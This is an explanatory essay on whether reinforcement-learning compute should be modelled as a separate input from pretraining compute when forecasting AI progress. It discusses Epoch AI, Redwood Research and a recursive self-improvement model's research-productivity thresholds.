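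Repeated RL also makes software progress harder to measure. One common approach is to compare models of equal capability and see how quickly the training compute they need falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that drop over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which Epoch AI cites as an absurd result from too few data points. The two companies also divided their compute differently, which a single total for training compute doesn't show.

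### The case for a single axis

Redwood Research defends effective compute as a useful baseline that leaves out some detail. In May 2025, it noted that METR's time horizon had risen surprisingly smoothly during the move to reasoning models, although the source of the gains had probably changed. New approaches appear and fade, and their effects tend to average out, as in other industries.

Earlier changes of method weren't constant multipliers either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which Epoch AI cites, compared a modern Transformer with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the data, the gain exceeds 20,000 times. Most of it comes from two changes, the Transformer itself and the better balance of parameters and training text that Hoffmann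 and colleagues found. Long-run estimates of software progress already average over such changes, so a forecaster looking ten or twenty years ahead can reasonably treat RL as another one.

This defence is weaker for a three-year forecast, which may cover one change of method or none. The horizon trend also looks less smooth than it did in May 2025, because later analyses found that growth had sped up in 2024.

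Commenters on the AI Futures post debated whether to plot progress against time or investment. One found that calendar time fitted computer chip progress up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment did. Another cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who found that across 62 technologies, cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Time and cumulative production give similar predictions because production usually grows exponentially. The predictions diverge when the growth of an input changes sharply, as the growth of RL compute does when it catches up with pretraining compute.

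Under the simplified joint law, a single compute axis works once RL takes a fixed share of training compute, because the law then reduces to one steeper curve. In the second and third years of the toy projection, a forecaster could drop RL as a separate input and get the same result by raising compute's yearly contribution from 3.5 to 5.3 (3.5 to the power 4/3). The single axis gives wrong forecasts while RL's share is changing or if one input approaches a ceiling.

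### What a two-input model would need

To model the transition, a forecaster has to know how much compute developers spend on each stage, how each stage's returns depend on the other, and how developers will divide their budgets. The joint law that Shen and colleagues fitted to chess models could describe these returns, but nobody has published its constants for frontier language models. The forecaster would also have to fix the length of answers.

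Forecasts may need a separate variable for the supply of RL tasks. Redwood Research argues that paying people to build training environments doesn't multiply training compute the way a better algorithm does, because a developer can keep buying environments, as it buys chips, and a rival can't copy the result by learning a few ideas. If AI systems generate the environments, the compute used to generate them can count as training compute. Redwood Research left open whether models like o3 relied on human-built or AI-generated environments.

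Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues present the most detailed recent model of AI-driven research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their model, capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, with data as a separate input, but RL compute isn't separated from pretraining compute. They acknowledge that scaling laws for RL "remain largely unpublished" and ask AI companies to disclose their post-training compute.

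Two of their extensions could accommodate RL. One divides algorithmic efficiency A between two necessary processes whose compute costs add, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both processes start at 1, A is 0.5. Improving only the second process tenfold raises A to 0.91, and improving it without limit brings A toward 1, so the total gain can't exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and RL limited by its base model would behave similarly. Their other extension gives inference its own compute and efficiency, in parallel with training. A modeller could treat RL the same way, though Cunningham and colleagues don't.

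They also note that improvements may help only at large scale. In their extreme example, capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute, so raising A above T does nothing until T also increases. Epoch AI similarly suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

The main calculation by Cunningham and colleagues depends on how RL is classified. They calculate how much each extra point on Epoch AI's index must raise AI researchers' productivity for progress to speed up with no growth in other inputs. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1, and that capability rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e. These assumptions give a threshold of 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate that the actual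 gain is at most 9% per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and that they think is probably too high. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Suppose instead that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess with post-training included. If research effort produced all of that growth, the return to research is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But effective compute then grows 35-fold a year while the index gains about 14 points, so each factor of e in effective compute is worth only 3.9 points. With both the higher return and the lower value per factor of e, the threshold is 12%, above the estimate.

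If the growth beyond threefold came from spending on RL, the return to research stays at 1 and the threshold is about 25%, nearly three times the current estimate. If better research produced that growth instead, the same record of progress implies a threshold slightly above the current estimate.
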